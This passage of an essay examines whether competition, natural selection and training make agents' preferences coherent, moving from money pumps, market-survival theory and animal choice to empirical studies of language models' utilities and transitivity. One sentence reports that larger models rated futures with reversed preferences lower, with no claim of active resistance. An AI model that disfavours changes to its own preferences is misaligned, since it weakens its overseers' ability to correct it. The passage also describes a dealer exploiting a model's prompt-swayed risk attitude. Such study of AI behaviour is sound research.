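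Exploitation may also weaken as it succeeds. If dealers ruin most of the circular traders, some dealers will have to find other work, and the remaining circular traders will be safer. An organism's advantage often depends on which others are present. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports tests on competing strains. If one strain outgrows a common rival by 10% and another outgrows it by 4%, the first should outgrow the second by 6%. Such predictions were clearly wrong in several combinations, typically by around 20% in either direction. The constant loss in the table is therefore a simplification that probably exaggerates how completely the circular traders disappear.

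### Which traders survive

The economist Milton Friedman made a similar argument about financial markets. According to Kogan, Ross and colleagues in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, he thought irrational traders would consistently lose money and disappear, and so could not affect prices in the long run.

In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) study which consumers survive in a market. Their main result concerns complete markets, where people can buy a claim that pays out if a given event happens, whatever the event, such as a dry June followed by a wet July. Competition in such markets leads to a Pareto-optimal allocation, meaning that nobody can gain unless someone else loses. They prove that in any such allocation, whether a consumer survives depends only on beliefs and discount factors, not on attitudes to risk. A discount factor is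 the weight someone gives to satisfaction next year compared with this year.

We can see why in the special case where satisfaction is the logarithm of consumption. Suppose Ann and Bob start with equal consumption, and there is one toss of a coin each year on which they can bet. After *t* years:

Ann's consumption / Bob's consumption = (*δ*ₐ/*δ*ᵦ)ᵗ × (*P*ₐ/*P*ᵦ)

Here *δ*ₐ and *δ*ᵦ are their discount factors, and *P*ₐ and *P*ᵦ are the probabilities they first gave to the exact sequence of heads and tails that came up. Ann knows that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, while Bob is sure it is fair. If they are equally patient and a hundred tosses produce 60 heads, Ann ends up consuming about 7.5 times as much as Bob. But if her discount factor is 0.95 and his is 0.98, he ends up consuming three times as much as she does, because she spends her wealth sooner.

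Blume and Easley find that, all else equal, competition favours traders who revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, as long as they didn't rule out the truth at the start. Among these traders, it favours those with fewer unknown quantities to learn. In a later paper, they showed that the earlier conditions for a trader's survival are necessary but not sufficient.

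Bob is wrong about the coin, but he is coherent. His beliefs and preferences can satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory, and he never accepts a bet that looks bad to him. The theorem is therefore mainly about accuracy and patience. It supports coherence only to the extent that Bayes' rule keeps a person's beliefs at different times consistent with one another.

Blume and Easley also show that the result can fail in incomplete markets, where people's tastes may affect who survives. For example, a farmer might wrongly expect a drought every year. In a complete market, he would buy drought insurance from people who know better and lose the premiums. If nobody sells such insurance, he may store grain instead, and after several good harvests he could be the richest farmer in the valley.

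Mistakes about risk can also make people rich. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models "noise traders" who misjudge how much returns vary. Suppose shares earn 6 percentage points a year more than a savings account on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. By a standard formula, a fairly cautious investor who knows this puts half her money in shares, while an equally cautious investor who thinks the variance is half its true size puts in all of hers.

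Before either of them spends anything, typical long-run growth is roughly the average return minus half the portfolio's variance. The first investor therefore earns about 2.5 points a year more than the savings account, and the second about 4. After a century, the mistaken investor would typically be more than four times as rich as the other. Only moderate mistakes help in this way. If he thought the variance was a tenth of its true size, by the same formula he would borrow heavily to hold shares worth five times his wealth, and he would almost certainly be ruined.

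De Long and colleagues found that noise traders can end up with a large share of all wealth with probability close to one, even though they take too much risk and consume more. However, they assumed that these traders don't affect prices, which is implausible if the traders own most of the market. Kogan and colleagues argue that the effect on prices has to be included. They also find that irrational traders can affect prices significantly even when their wealth has become negligible, so Friedman's second conclusion doesn't follow from his first.

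### How competition between dealers protects their customers

Noise traders have false beliefs, but a dealer cannot use them as money pumps for that reason alone. For people who can be money-pumped, the number of dealers matters a great deal. Laibson's (2018) lecture slides, *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, describe someone who thinks that eating an apple will save his life and would pay $10 million for one. He pays only the ordinary price because sellers compete for his business. If he thought that only one farm's apples would save him, its owner could charge him the full $10 million.

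Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a similar result for people whose preferences change over time. In competitive equilibrium, no consumer takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with. The theorem holds whatever she believes about her own future behaviour, but it assumes that her preferences are time-separable, which means roughly that her enjoyment of today's consumption doesn't depend on yesterday's or tomorrow's.

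In Laibson's example, a consumer has 3 units of goods for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3. Each day, she gives each later day half as much weight as the present. So on day 1 she cares equally about days 2 and 3, but on day 2 she cares half as much about day 3 as about day 2. She doesn't foresee this change.

| Goods for days 1, 2 and 3 | One dealer | Competing dealers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
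| After trading on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After trading on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

On day 1, she wants to even out her consumption over the next two days. A single dealer arranges this but keeps 0.17 units, the most he can take without making the trade unattractive to her. On day 2, she wants to consume more immediately, and she loses another 0.16 units in the next trade. She has now lost something on every day. If there are several dealers, they undercut one another until none of them keeps anything. On day 1 she then moves half a unit from day 2 to day 3, and on day 2 she moves it back without losing anything.

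The theorem is about changes over time, so it doesn't strictly cover someone who, at a single moment, prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. But dealers would probably compete for her too. If one charges a cent per swap, another can charge half a cent, and the price will fall towards what a swap costs the dealer. If swaps cost the dealer nothing, she can trade fruit all day and be no poorer than a consistent trader. Competition between dealers would thus remove the loss that was supposed to drive her out of the market. Laibson and Yariv point out that we cannot tell from the absence of money pumps in a market whether the people in it have standard preferences.

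The theorem protects only the consumer's total stock of goods. In another of Laibson's examples, she starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for days 1, 2 and 3. On day 1 she borrows half a unit from day 2, expecting to leave day 3 alone, but on day 2 she replaces it from day 3. She ends with 3, 2 and 1. The total is still six units, but on each day, by that day's preferences, she is worse off than if she had never traded. She also has less on the last day. In a longer contest, she might lose ground through impatience even if nobody money-pumped her.

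The theorem also does not apply to a market that has no competitive equilibrium. Gabrieli and Ghosal show that with changeable preferences of this kind, an equilibrium may not exist, even in a simple economy with three periods and no uncertainty.

### How exploitation comes back

An earlier version of the proof, by Yariv and Laibson (2004), considers markets where trading has a cost. Money pumps are plausible in such markets, but only for people who wrongly predict their own behaviour. Someone who knew she would reverse today's trade tomorrow would not pay for either trade. Laibson's consumer would lose nothing if she foresaw her change of mind, even if she had only one dealer to trade with.

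Competition also doesn't stop sellers from hiding part of the price. Laibson mentions a printer that cost $29.99 with its first cartridges, while every replacement set cost another $29.99, and reports that only 3% of printer buyers knew what ink would cost them per page. His model of bank accounts shows why an honest competitor might not help. In an example with invented figures, an account costs a bank $100 a year to run. Half the customers pay $90 in unexpected fees, and the other half avoid the fees through effort equivalent to $20. Competition drives the price down to $55, at which the bank breaks even. The careless customers pay $145 altogether, while the careful ones give up $75 in money and effort.

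Now a rival offers an account for $100 with no fees. The careless customers think they are paying $55, so they stay. If the rival explains the fees to them, they become careful customers and still stay, because $75 is less than $100, so nobody profits from educating them. The bank doesn't profit from their mistake either, because their money goes toward a cheaper account for the careful customers. This gradually makes careless people poorer than careful ones, though their mistake is poor foresight, which needn't violate any axiom.

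Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, find a similar problem with loans. A lender offers a cheap plan for quick repayment and an expensive option to delay. The borrower signs up expecting to repay quickly, but changes her mind when the first payment is due. Lenders in this model make no profit, yet she borrows too much and pays more than she expected. This happens even if she underestimates her future impatience by a tiny amount. A borrower who predicts her impatience exactly can commit herself by choosing a loan with a single repayment plan.

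In other markets, competition doesn't return the profits to customers even as a group. To return all the money it makes from hidden fees, a bank might have to pay people to open accounts, which would attract people who wanted only the payment and would avoid every fee. Heidhues and colleagues argue that this threat keeps upfront prices from falling far enough to return these profits, so firms keep profiting from their customers' mistakes.

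People can also be wrong about what they are buying. Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, consider people who look at one previous buyer of a lottery ticket and buy a ticket if that person did well. Suppose a ticket brings a net gain of $1 with a probability of 60% and a net loss of $10 otherwise. On average it loses $3.40, but 60% of these people will look at a winner and buy a ticket. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that a market can exploit such people through speculation in an asset that has no value of its own. Laibson and Yariv's theorem allows for mistakes about one's own future behaviour, but that doesn't help someone who judges an asset by one lucky owner.

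### Animals that choose in circles

Some animals seem to have intransitive preferences, even though the resource that matters in nature is surviving offspring and we might expect animals that waste food or effort to leave fewer of them. According to Bateson (2002), Waite found in 2001 that gray jays broke two versions of transitivity when they chose between pairs of feeding options that differed in two respects. Shafir had found the same in honeybees.

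Animals don't choose the same way every time, so weak and strong stochastic transitivity are both defined using probabilities. Suppose a jay picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. The weak version requires it to pick A over C at least half the time. The strong version requires it to pick A over C at least as often as the more frequent of the other two choices. Violating the weak version is more serious, because the bird's usual choices then fail to form a ranking.

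The bird may have chosen differently because its state changed between tests. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* emphasises that the value of a food depends on the animal's state as well as on the food. If one pair of options provides larger meals than the other, the bird may be less hungry in that test. It could then choose differently in the two tests without being irrational, just as a person may want bread before dinner and coffee after it.

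Houston, McNamara and Steer went further in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (2007), showing that choosing in circles can be the best policy. In their model, an option the animal doesn't take can still matter as insurance against a run of bad luck. For example, a bird might feed in a safe place with little food as long as it knows of a dangerous place with plenty, where it could go if it were starving. Without the dangerous place, it might have to keep its reserves up by feeding somewhere slightly riskier. Its best choice therefore depends on which options will be available later, and each pair of options in an experiment suggests a different set of future options.

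*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) obtains a similar result for an animal that gains food as fast as possible, when options may soon disappear or better ones may return. BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational* reports that for some food values and probabilities, an animal following the best policy prefers B to A, C to B and A to C.

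An invented example shows how disappearing food can lead to circular choices. A bird has plenty of time and wants to eat as much as it can, but food it leaves soon disappears.

| Food | Value to the bird | Time to eat | Gone if left for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beetle | 3 | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Berry | 2 | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Nut | 5 | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |

If the bird is offered the beetle and the berry, it should take the beetle first, because the berry will still be there afterwards. If it is offered the berry and the nut, it should eat the berry and then the nut. If it is offered the nut and the beetle, it can get only one, so it should take the nut. An observer who recorded its first choices would see beetle over berry, berry over nut and nut over beetle, even though the bird gets as much food as possible from every pair.

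This bird's preferences are consistent, because it is choosing between whole meals and always picks the larger one. They look circular only because the observer has described its options too narrowly, like the friend who treated an apple at breakfast and an apple at dinner as the same thing.

But suppose the bird simply inherited the habits of taking beetles before berries and berries before nuts, and doesn't know why it chooses this way. In a laboratory where the experimenter removes whatever it doesn't pick, it will take a berry worth 2 and lose a nut worth 5. *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (2007), by Houston, McNamara and Steer, makes the general point that several rules may work well where an animal evolved, and some of them may work very badly in a new environment.

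One objection to optimality models is that an ingenious biologist can make any behaviour look optimal. *Irrational choice and the value of information* defends these models and treats failed predictions as a way to improve them. This is reasonable if the improved model predicts something new. In the invented case, a bird that can learn should stop choosing in circles once it finds that leftovers always disappear at once, and should then prefer nuts to beetles and beetles to berries. If it kept choosing in circles, we would need another explanation.

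The models show that a well-adapted animal could choose as the jays did, but they don't show that adaptation explains the jays' choices. Some inconsistencies may be side effects of how an animal is built. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* describes a tiny worm that moves towards certain smells. With a neutral third option, about twice as many worms went to one smell as to another. When the experimenters replaced the neutral option with a third smell, only about 10% of the worms went to it, but the preference between the first two reversed. The experimenters trace this sort of behaviour to the way smells affect one another inside single sensory neurons. This mechanism explains how the reversal happens but gives no reason to think that the reversal benefits the worm.

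Other animals are more consistent, at least where the choice is important. In Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues' *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (2017), male flies ranked a varied set of female lines transitively, and their choices gave them more offspring. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, monkeys sometimes made intransitive choices between foods when they were full and had less at stake, and chose more consistently when they were hungry.

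We should expect natural selection to produce animals that do well in their usual surroundings. This will often make them consistent, particularly about things that affect how many offspring they have, but not always in a way an experimenter can recognise. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* concludes that "natural selection does not operate under principles of coherence". That is true of the process, but coherence may still be a common result.

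### What human evolution suggests

Grace infers that the forces pushing agents toward coherence can't be overwhelming, since humans have not been "whipped into coherence in mere hundreds of thousands of years". Her example is the Allais paradox, in which people remain stubbornly incoherent.

We can use the fruit traders' arithmetic to estimate how weak natural selection against incoherence must have been. Suppose 99% of early humans had an incoherent habit that they passed on to their children, and that it left them with 0.1% fewer surviving children than everyone else. With 25-year generations, the share of people with the habit would fall to 1% in about 230,000 years. If the disadvantage was 0.01%, this would take about 2.3 million years.

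A habit that is still nearly universal has therefore probably reduced people's surviving children by less than one in a thousand, after allowing for any benefits. The other main possibility is that hardly anyone was ever born without it, in which case selection had little variation to act on. Grace's remark is right if it means the force on humans was weak compared with everything else that affected them. But we can infer little from this about how strong the force would be elsewhere. Our ancestors seldom met anyone who offered them numbered tickets, or who knew their tastes well enough to lead them through a circle of trades. A habit that does damage only in such situations could survive as long as they stayed rare.

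Grace herself warns against reading too much into the delay. She notes that well-designed computers have done things that took humans hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, and that the force depends on how hard reform is. A programmer can sometimes change a line of code, while a species has to wait for a suitable mutation.

She also suggests that some apparent incoherence may have been useful, because hypocrisy can benefit social animals and dishonesty is complicated. A hunter might sincerely condemn anyone who takes more than their share of meat, but take extra himself when nobody is looking. His principles conflict with his choices, but he gets both the meat and a good reputation. A coherent liar could get both too, but he would have to remember what he had told everyone and might give himself away, so real inconsistency could be easier for a creature with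 limited memory and a face that shows its feelings.

This is plausible, but Grace offers it only as a possibility. The animal models give it limited support, because the bird with the beetle only looks inconsistent, whereas the hunter would gain from a real conflict between what he values and what he does. It is also unclear how hypocrisy would explain the Allais paradox, where people choose between gambles and have nobody to deceive. As with the fruit shop's rule about returns, such a benefit would explain an inconsistency only if it had helped people survive or raise children.

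## How designers and training can make an AI system more coherent

Designers can look for a costly inconsistency in a program and remove it without waiting for competition to do so. Grace's Assistant-Bot, for example, pays $2 a week for morning classes at its user's gym and then gives them up for a $1 discount, so it values them at $2 or more in one comparison and at $1 or less in the next. If it gave the classes any single value, it would have refused at least one of these trades.

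The user pays $6 a week for less than the first offer would have provided for $5, and so loses at least $52 a year. Grace points out that makers and users who prefer money to nothing, and can alter the program, have much the same incentive to stop this as the program does. The program doesn't have to notice or care about the loss. If 100,000 people use Assistant-Bot, together they lose at least $5.2 million a year, and one repair would save all of it. The grocery shoppers had a much weaker incentive, since each household would have had to correct its own habits to save about $3 a month.

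However, the incentive to fix an inconsistency depends on who bears the loss. If the gym pays Assistant-Bot's maker a commission on upgrades, the maker profits from the inconsistency and may not fix it until users complain.

### Coherence and agreement with the makers

People may also want to change a program that is already coherent. Grace returns to her creature that values red balls more on Tuesdays, and supposes it is an AI with an owner. The owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. Together they have paid $2 more than the price the owner turned down, so the owner has reason to correct the AI.

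What the owner wants here is an AI that agrees with them, which will make the AI coherent only if the owner is. A shopping assistant that copied the fruit trader's choices faithfully would trade in circles too. A group can have the same problem even if all its members are coherent. Suppose a company asks three people to rank the fruits:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | apple | pear | quince |
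| Bob | pear | quince | apple |
| Cara | quince | apple | pear |

Two of the three prefer apple to pear, two prefer pear to quince, and two prefer quince to apple. If the company trains a program to follow the majority in each comparison, the program will learn the fruit trader's circular preferences.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match the votes of simulated citizens. A larger model played six Americans, with profiles drawn from census data, for each choice between two outcomes, and Llama was trained to pick each outcome about as often as they did. On questions held back from training, its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. So developers can change a model's stated preferences directly, without taking its money or giving it an argument. But the method doesn't require the votes to fit a single ranking,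 so the experiment is evidence that training can make a model agree with a target, which may or may not be coherent.

In the same study, larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that any of the models actively resisted such changes.

### What training corrects

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a scoring rule assigns the result a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program's parameters so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. Suppose Assistant-Bot's makers run it through practice conversations with imaginary gyms. It has already taken the upgrade, and a parameter *a* determines the probability *p* that it also takes the discount:

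*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

If *a* is 1.386, Assistant-Bot takes the discount with probability *p* = 80%. When it does, the user ends up a dollar poorer and the reward is −1. A standard rule then changes *a* by the learning rate times the reward times (1 − *p*). With a learning rate of 0.5, the change is 0.5 × (−1) × 0.2 = −0.1, so *a* falls to 1.286 and *p* to about 78%. Further losses lower both, until Assistant-Bot seldom takes the discount after the upgrade.

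Nothing in this process refers to transitivity or expected utility. The algorithm responds only to rewards, so if no practice conversation includes a discount, the inconsistency doesn't lower the reward and the algorithm has no basis for correcting it. Adjusting a language model's parameters for gyms also affects how it handles phone contracts, so the correction may carry over, but the rewards don't guarantee it.

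Training can even strengthen an inconsistency. Suppose the makers reward each purchase separately, according to whether the user approves at the time. The user likes the sound of morning classes and scores the upgrade positively, then likes saving a dollar and does the same for the discount. The algorithm makes both steps more likely. To correct this, the makers have to score the whole series of purchases.

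*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) gives an example of how narrow such corrections can be. After training in moral argument, a language model changed its verdict about half as often as before when experimenters presented the same moral choices differently. But in a separate test where it judged pairs of arguments, a role the training had not rewarded, its rate of changed answers rose from 29.9% to 38.5%.

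### The model and the system around it

*Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a short essay, argues that training is unlikely to produce a system that maximises one fixed utility function in every situation. It treats values as influences on decisions. Each influence operates in particular contexts, and rewards strengthen or weaken it. On this view, Assistant-Bot could learn one habit for gyms and another for phone contracts without coming to value a dollar the same in both. The author calls the essay low-confidence speculation and asks for research into which training environments favour coherence and how strongly.

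One reader replied that such influences might gradually stop interfering with one another without merging into a single utility function. Ordinary training seems more likely to produce this than a merger, since two habits will sometimes reduce reward if they undermine each other but not if they never interact.

Another reader pointed out that builders can always put a model inside a loop that evaluates its plans. For example, Assistant-Bot could propose contracts while a separate calculator compares each one with every earlier offer and rejects any that costs more and provides less. This would reject the $6 contract and protect the user's money, although the model would still value morning classes inconsistently. If someone used the model without the calculator, the user would lose money again.

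A company that wants a program to finish a long task has a strong reason to stop it from undoing its own work. The company has much less reason to care whether it does this by changing the model's parameters, adding a calculator or having a person check the result. So even if competition and customers push AI products firmly towards coherence, the models inside them may not become as coherent.

### Fitting utilities to a language model

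Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure how coherent models already are. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options.

They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average utility *μ*, but the utility that counts in a particular comparison varies randomly around it with variance *σ*². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is:

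P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)]

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If the average utility of *x* is 1 higher than that of *y*, and both utilities have a variance of one half, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. If utilities estimated from some comparisons also predict the model's choices in other comparisons, the choices fit a single ranking well.

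Utility functions fitted the choices of larger and more capable models better. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but for the largest models the rate was below 1%. Larger models also assigned gambles utilities that were closer to the expected utilities of their outcomes. When the experimenters asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

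These results are impressive because nobody had trained the models specifically to be coherent. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the results depend on how the experimenters interpreted some odd answers. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often chose "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Averaging over both orders counts these answers as a 50% preference for each outcome. Mazeika and colleagues consider choosing the same letter a way for models to express indifference when they have to choose, and report that the utilities predict choices much better after averaging.

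That improvement doesn't establish indifference, because averaging would also remove a mere habit of answering "A". It also doesn't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. A better test would be to improve one outcome slightly. An indifferent model should then choose the improved outcome in either position, while a model with a preferential gap might keep answering "A".

Wording can affect these habits too. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) compares 50 ways of asking for a preference and finds that models seem to favour the first option more strongly when questions are phrased as commands. Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated this sort of criticism. They varied the language, spelling, phrasing and labels of their questions, and found that the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed much the same. But researchers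 can easily choose checks that their result will pass. Khan (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examines surveys of models' cultural values and shows that narrow experiments and selective evidence can give an incomplete picture of those values.

### Newer tests of transitivity

More recent models also look coherent by this method. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits rankings to choices that seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, made among religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. The paper then uses the same rankings in experiments on behaviour, and its title indicates that the preferences failed to act as incentives there. If so, a model can have a consistent ranking of outcomes that does little to motivate it.

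A ranking can also predict most choices while missing a pattern in the rest. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models compared every pair of 50 items on each of four subjects: jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and whom a runaway car should kill. The researchers used four wordings, presented each pair in both orders, and tested the choices for strong stochastic transitivity, the stricter of the two standards biologists have applied to jays.

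In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all combinations of model and subject, such inconsistencies were too large for a single ranking with independent random errors to explain. They remained significant when Chawla and colleagues analysed each wording and order separately.

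Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses different ones on different occasions, perhaps because it has learned from millions of writers with incompatible values. If a model used Ann's, Bob's and Cara's rankings a third of the time each, it would choose apple over pear two thirds of the time, and it would choose pear over quince and quince over apple just as often.

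This explanation is more convincing for moral questions than for questions of fact. By the same method, OLMo 3 7B seemed to have nearly five rankings of American cities by population. Only one ranking is correct, so patchy knowledge is a more natural explanation than multiple values. Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings, not that they found those rankings inside the models.

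Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, come close to the test for indifference suggested above. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, which people and GPT-5.5 checked. The researchers then compared all seven versions with the same 30 alternatives, 20 times each. If a model prefers A to B and an improved A to A, it should also prefer the improved A to B. So as the outcome improves, the model should never choose it less often over the same alternative. This table shows how often three versions of GPT-5.4 met that standard.

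| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano, the smallest | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard, the largest | 41.3% | 58.6% |

All three versions were more coherent with "reasoning", which means working through the question before answering. The smallest model with reasoning was more coherent than the largest without it. The largest was less coherent than Mini with or without reasoning, which is evidence against a simple rule that coherence increases with size.

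The standard is strict, because a single drop from 10 choices out of 20 to 9 counts as a failure, but it is also lenient, because a model that always chose the fixed alternative would pass without responding to the improvements. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models than for measuring how coherent each one is. Ajavi and colleagues also suggest using their test as a reward in training. Makers would then penalise incoherence directly, as *Revealed Rationality* proposes, instead of waiting for it to reduce reward in some other task.

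### Gambles and the Allais pattern

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several models' choices between gambles satisfied completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Here too, the models complied more when they reasoned first. One small model, Qwen3-4B, mostly chose whichever option paid more on average.

A model that calculates averages should avoid the Allais paradox. In the version with $2,400 and $2,500, the first gamble pays $2,409 on average, compared with $2,400 for certain. In the second choice, the $2,500 tickets pay $825 on average and the $2,400 tickets $816. The model will therefore choose the $2,500 gamble both times, which satisfies independence. But the arithmetic alone would make it consistent, without any reasoning about independence. A cautious person who chose the $2,400 option both times would be just as coherent.

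If a model did show the Allais pattern, its makers would still have to work out what to correct. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that the pattern may reflect preferences that satisfy independence but don't fully order the options, although most people read it as a violation of independence.

Averages can hide inconsistency in another way. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests whether models prefer investments with higher returns and lower risk. By its definition, a model can satisfy this preference axiom and still sometimes choose the worse investment, as long as it chooses the better one more often. A customer who relied on the model's advice only once could therefore get the worse recommendation.

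Tak and colleagues also found that prompts could greatly change a model's attitude to risk. Models told to feel mild fear never gambled. Suppose a dealer charges Qwen3 $5, less than it would have paid, for a ticket with a 10% chance of winning $100. The dealer then sends it a frightening message and offers to buy the ticket back for $4. If Qwen3 accepts, it loses a dollar, even though its choices may have been coherent under each prompt. A developer who tested the model only with neutral prompts would miss this problem.

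A model would not learn from these losses on its own if its parameters stayed fixed while people used it, so the dealer could repeat the trick in a thousand separate conversations. To stop him, someone would have to notice the pattern and retrain the model or add a safeguard.

### Another meaning of "incoherence"

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, report that AI models' failures become more incoherent the longer the models reason. This seems to contradict the finding that reasoning makes preferences more coherent, but Hägele and colleagues are measuring something else. They ask whether a model makes the same mistake each time or a different one. They divide its average error into two parts:

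error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error.

Error-incoherence is very different from having incoherent preferences, as the fruit trader shows. Suppose the correct result is to finish the day with ten cents, and her circular preferences always leave her with four. Her squared bias is 36 and her variance is zero, so her error-incoherence is zero. A second trader has coherent preferences but accidentally loses two cents every other day. He averages nine cents, with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1, so his error-incoherence is 50%. His error-incoherence is higher than hers even though his preferences are coherent and he loses much less money.

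Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors varied more on questions that took longer, which were usually harder. Even on the same science question, answers with longer reasoning had higher error-incoherence, though they were about as accurate as shorter ones. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, the variable part of their errors shrank faster than the rest. On the hardest questions it tended to shrink more slowly, though this trend was noisy.

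When the experimenters allowed models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. So allowing more reasoning can help, even though unusually long reasoning on a particular question is a sign of higher error-incoherence.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail unpredictably, as in an industrial accident, than by steadily pursuing the wrong goal. Their results support this for tasks where the training objective is close to what people want. They worry that with a badly chosen objective, a capable model's errors would be mostly bias, meaning consistent rather than random error.

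Makers can reduce variance by averaging several attempts. In one test, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. But combining attempts can make circular preferences worse. A model that used Ann's, Bob's and Cara's rankings equally often would choose apple over pear two thirds of the time. If its makers used the majority choice from 31 attempts, it would do so about 97% of the time. The same goes for pear over quince and quince over apple. The system would become much more predictable, so a dealer could exploit it more reliably.

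### Showing a model its own inconsistency

Someone could also put a coherence argument in a language model's input. They could show the model three of its own choices, explain that these reveal circular preferences, and ask whether it would change one. The argument could then affect the model's answers without changing its parameters.

Inputs can make a model more consistent. *Consistency Is Not Validity* reports that a few worked examples in the prompt made an untrained version of its model more consistent than any trained version when the options were reordered. But the examples also made the model more likely to accept a user's framing of a question. So a model that revised its choices after reading a money-pump argument might have followed the reasoning, or might just have gone along with the user.

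Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment on people could be adapted to test whether a model understands an argument for coherence. The experimenter could defend transitivity in some conversations and its opposite, which requires circular choices, in others. A model that understood the argument should revise its choices only when the experimenter defends transitivity. The experimenter could then offer new options in the same conversation to see whether the model had learned a general rule or only corrected three answers.

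Finally, the experimenter should start a new conversation without the argument. If the parameters haven't changed and the system has no memory of the earlier conversation, we should expect the circular choices to return, even if the system understood the argument perfectly.

Designers could make the change last longer. They could put the argument in the instructions the model receives at the start of every conversation, or let the model save a note to itself. The model would then reread the argument each time and have to apply it again to whatever options it faced. Designers could also train the model on its revised answers, which could change its choices even in conversations where nobody mentions money pumps. The argument would then have helped change the model itself, but only because the designers chose which revisions to keep.
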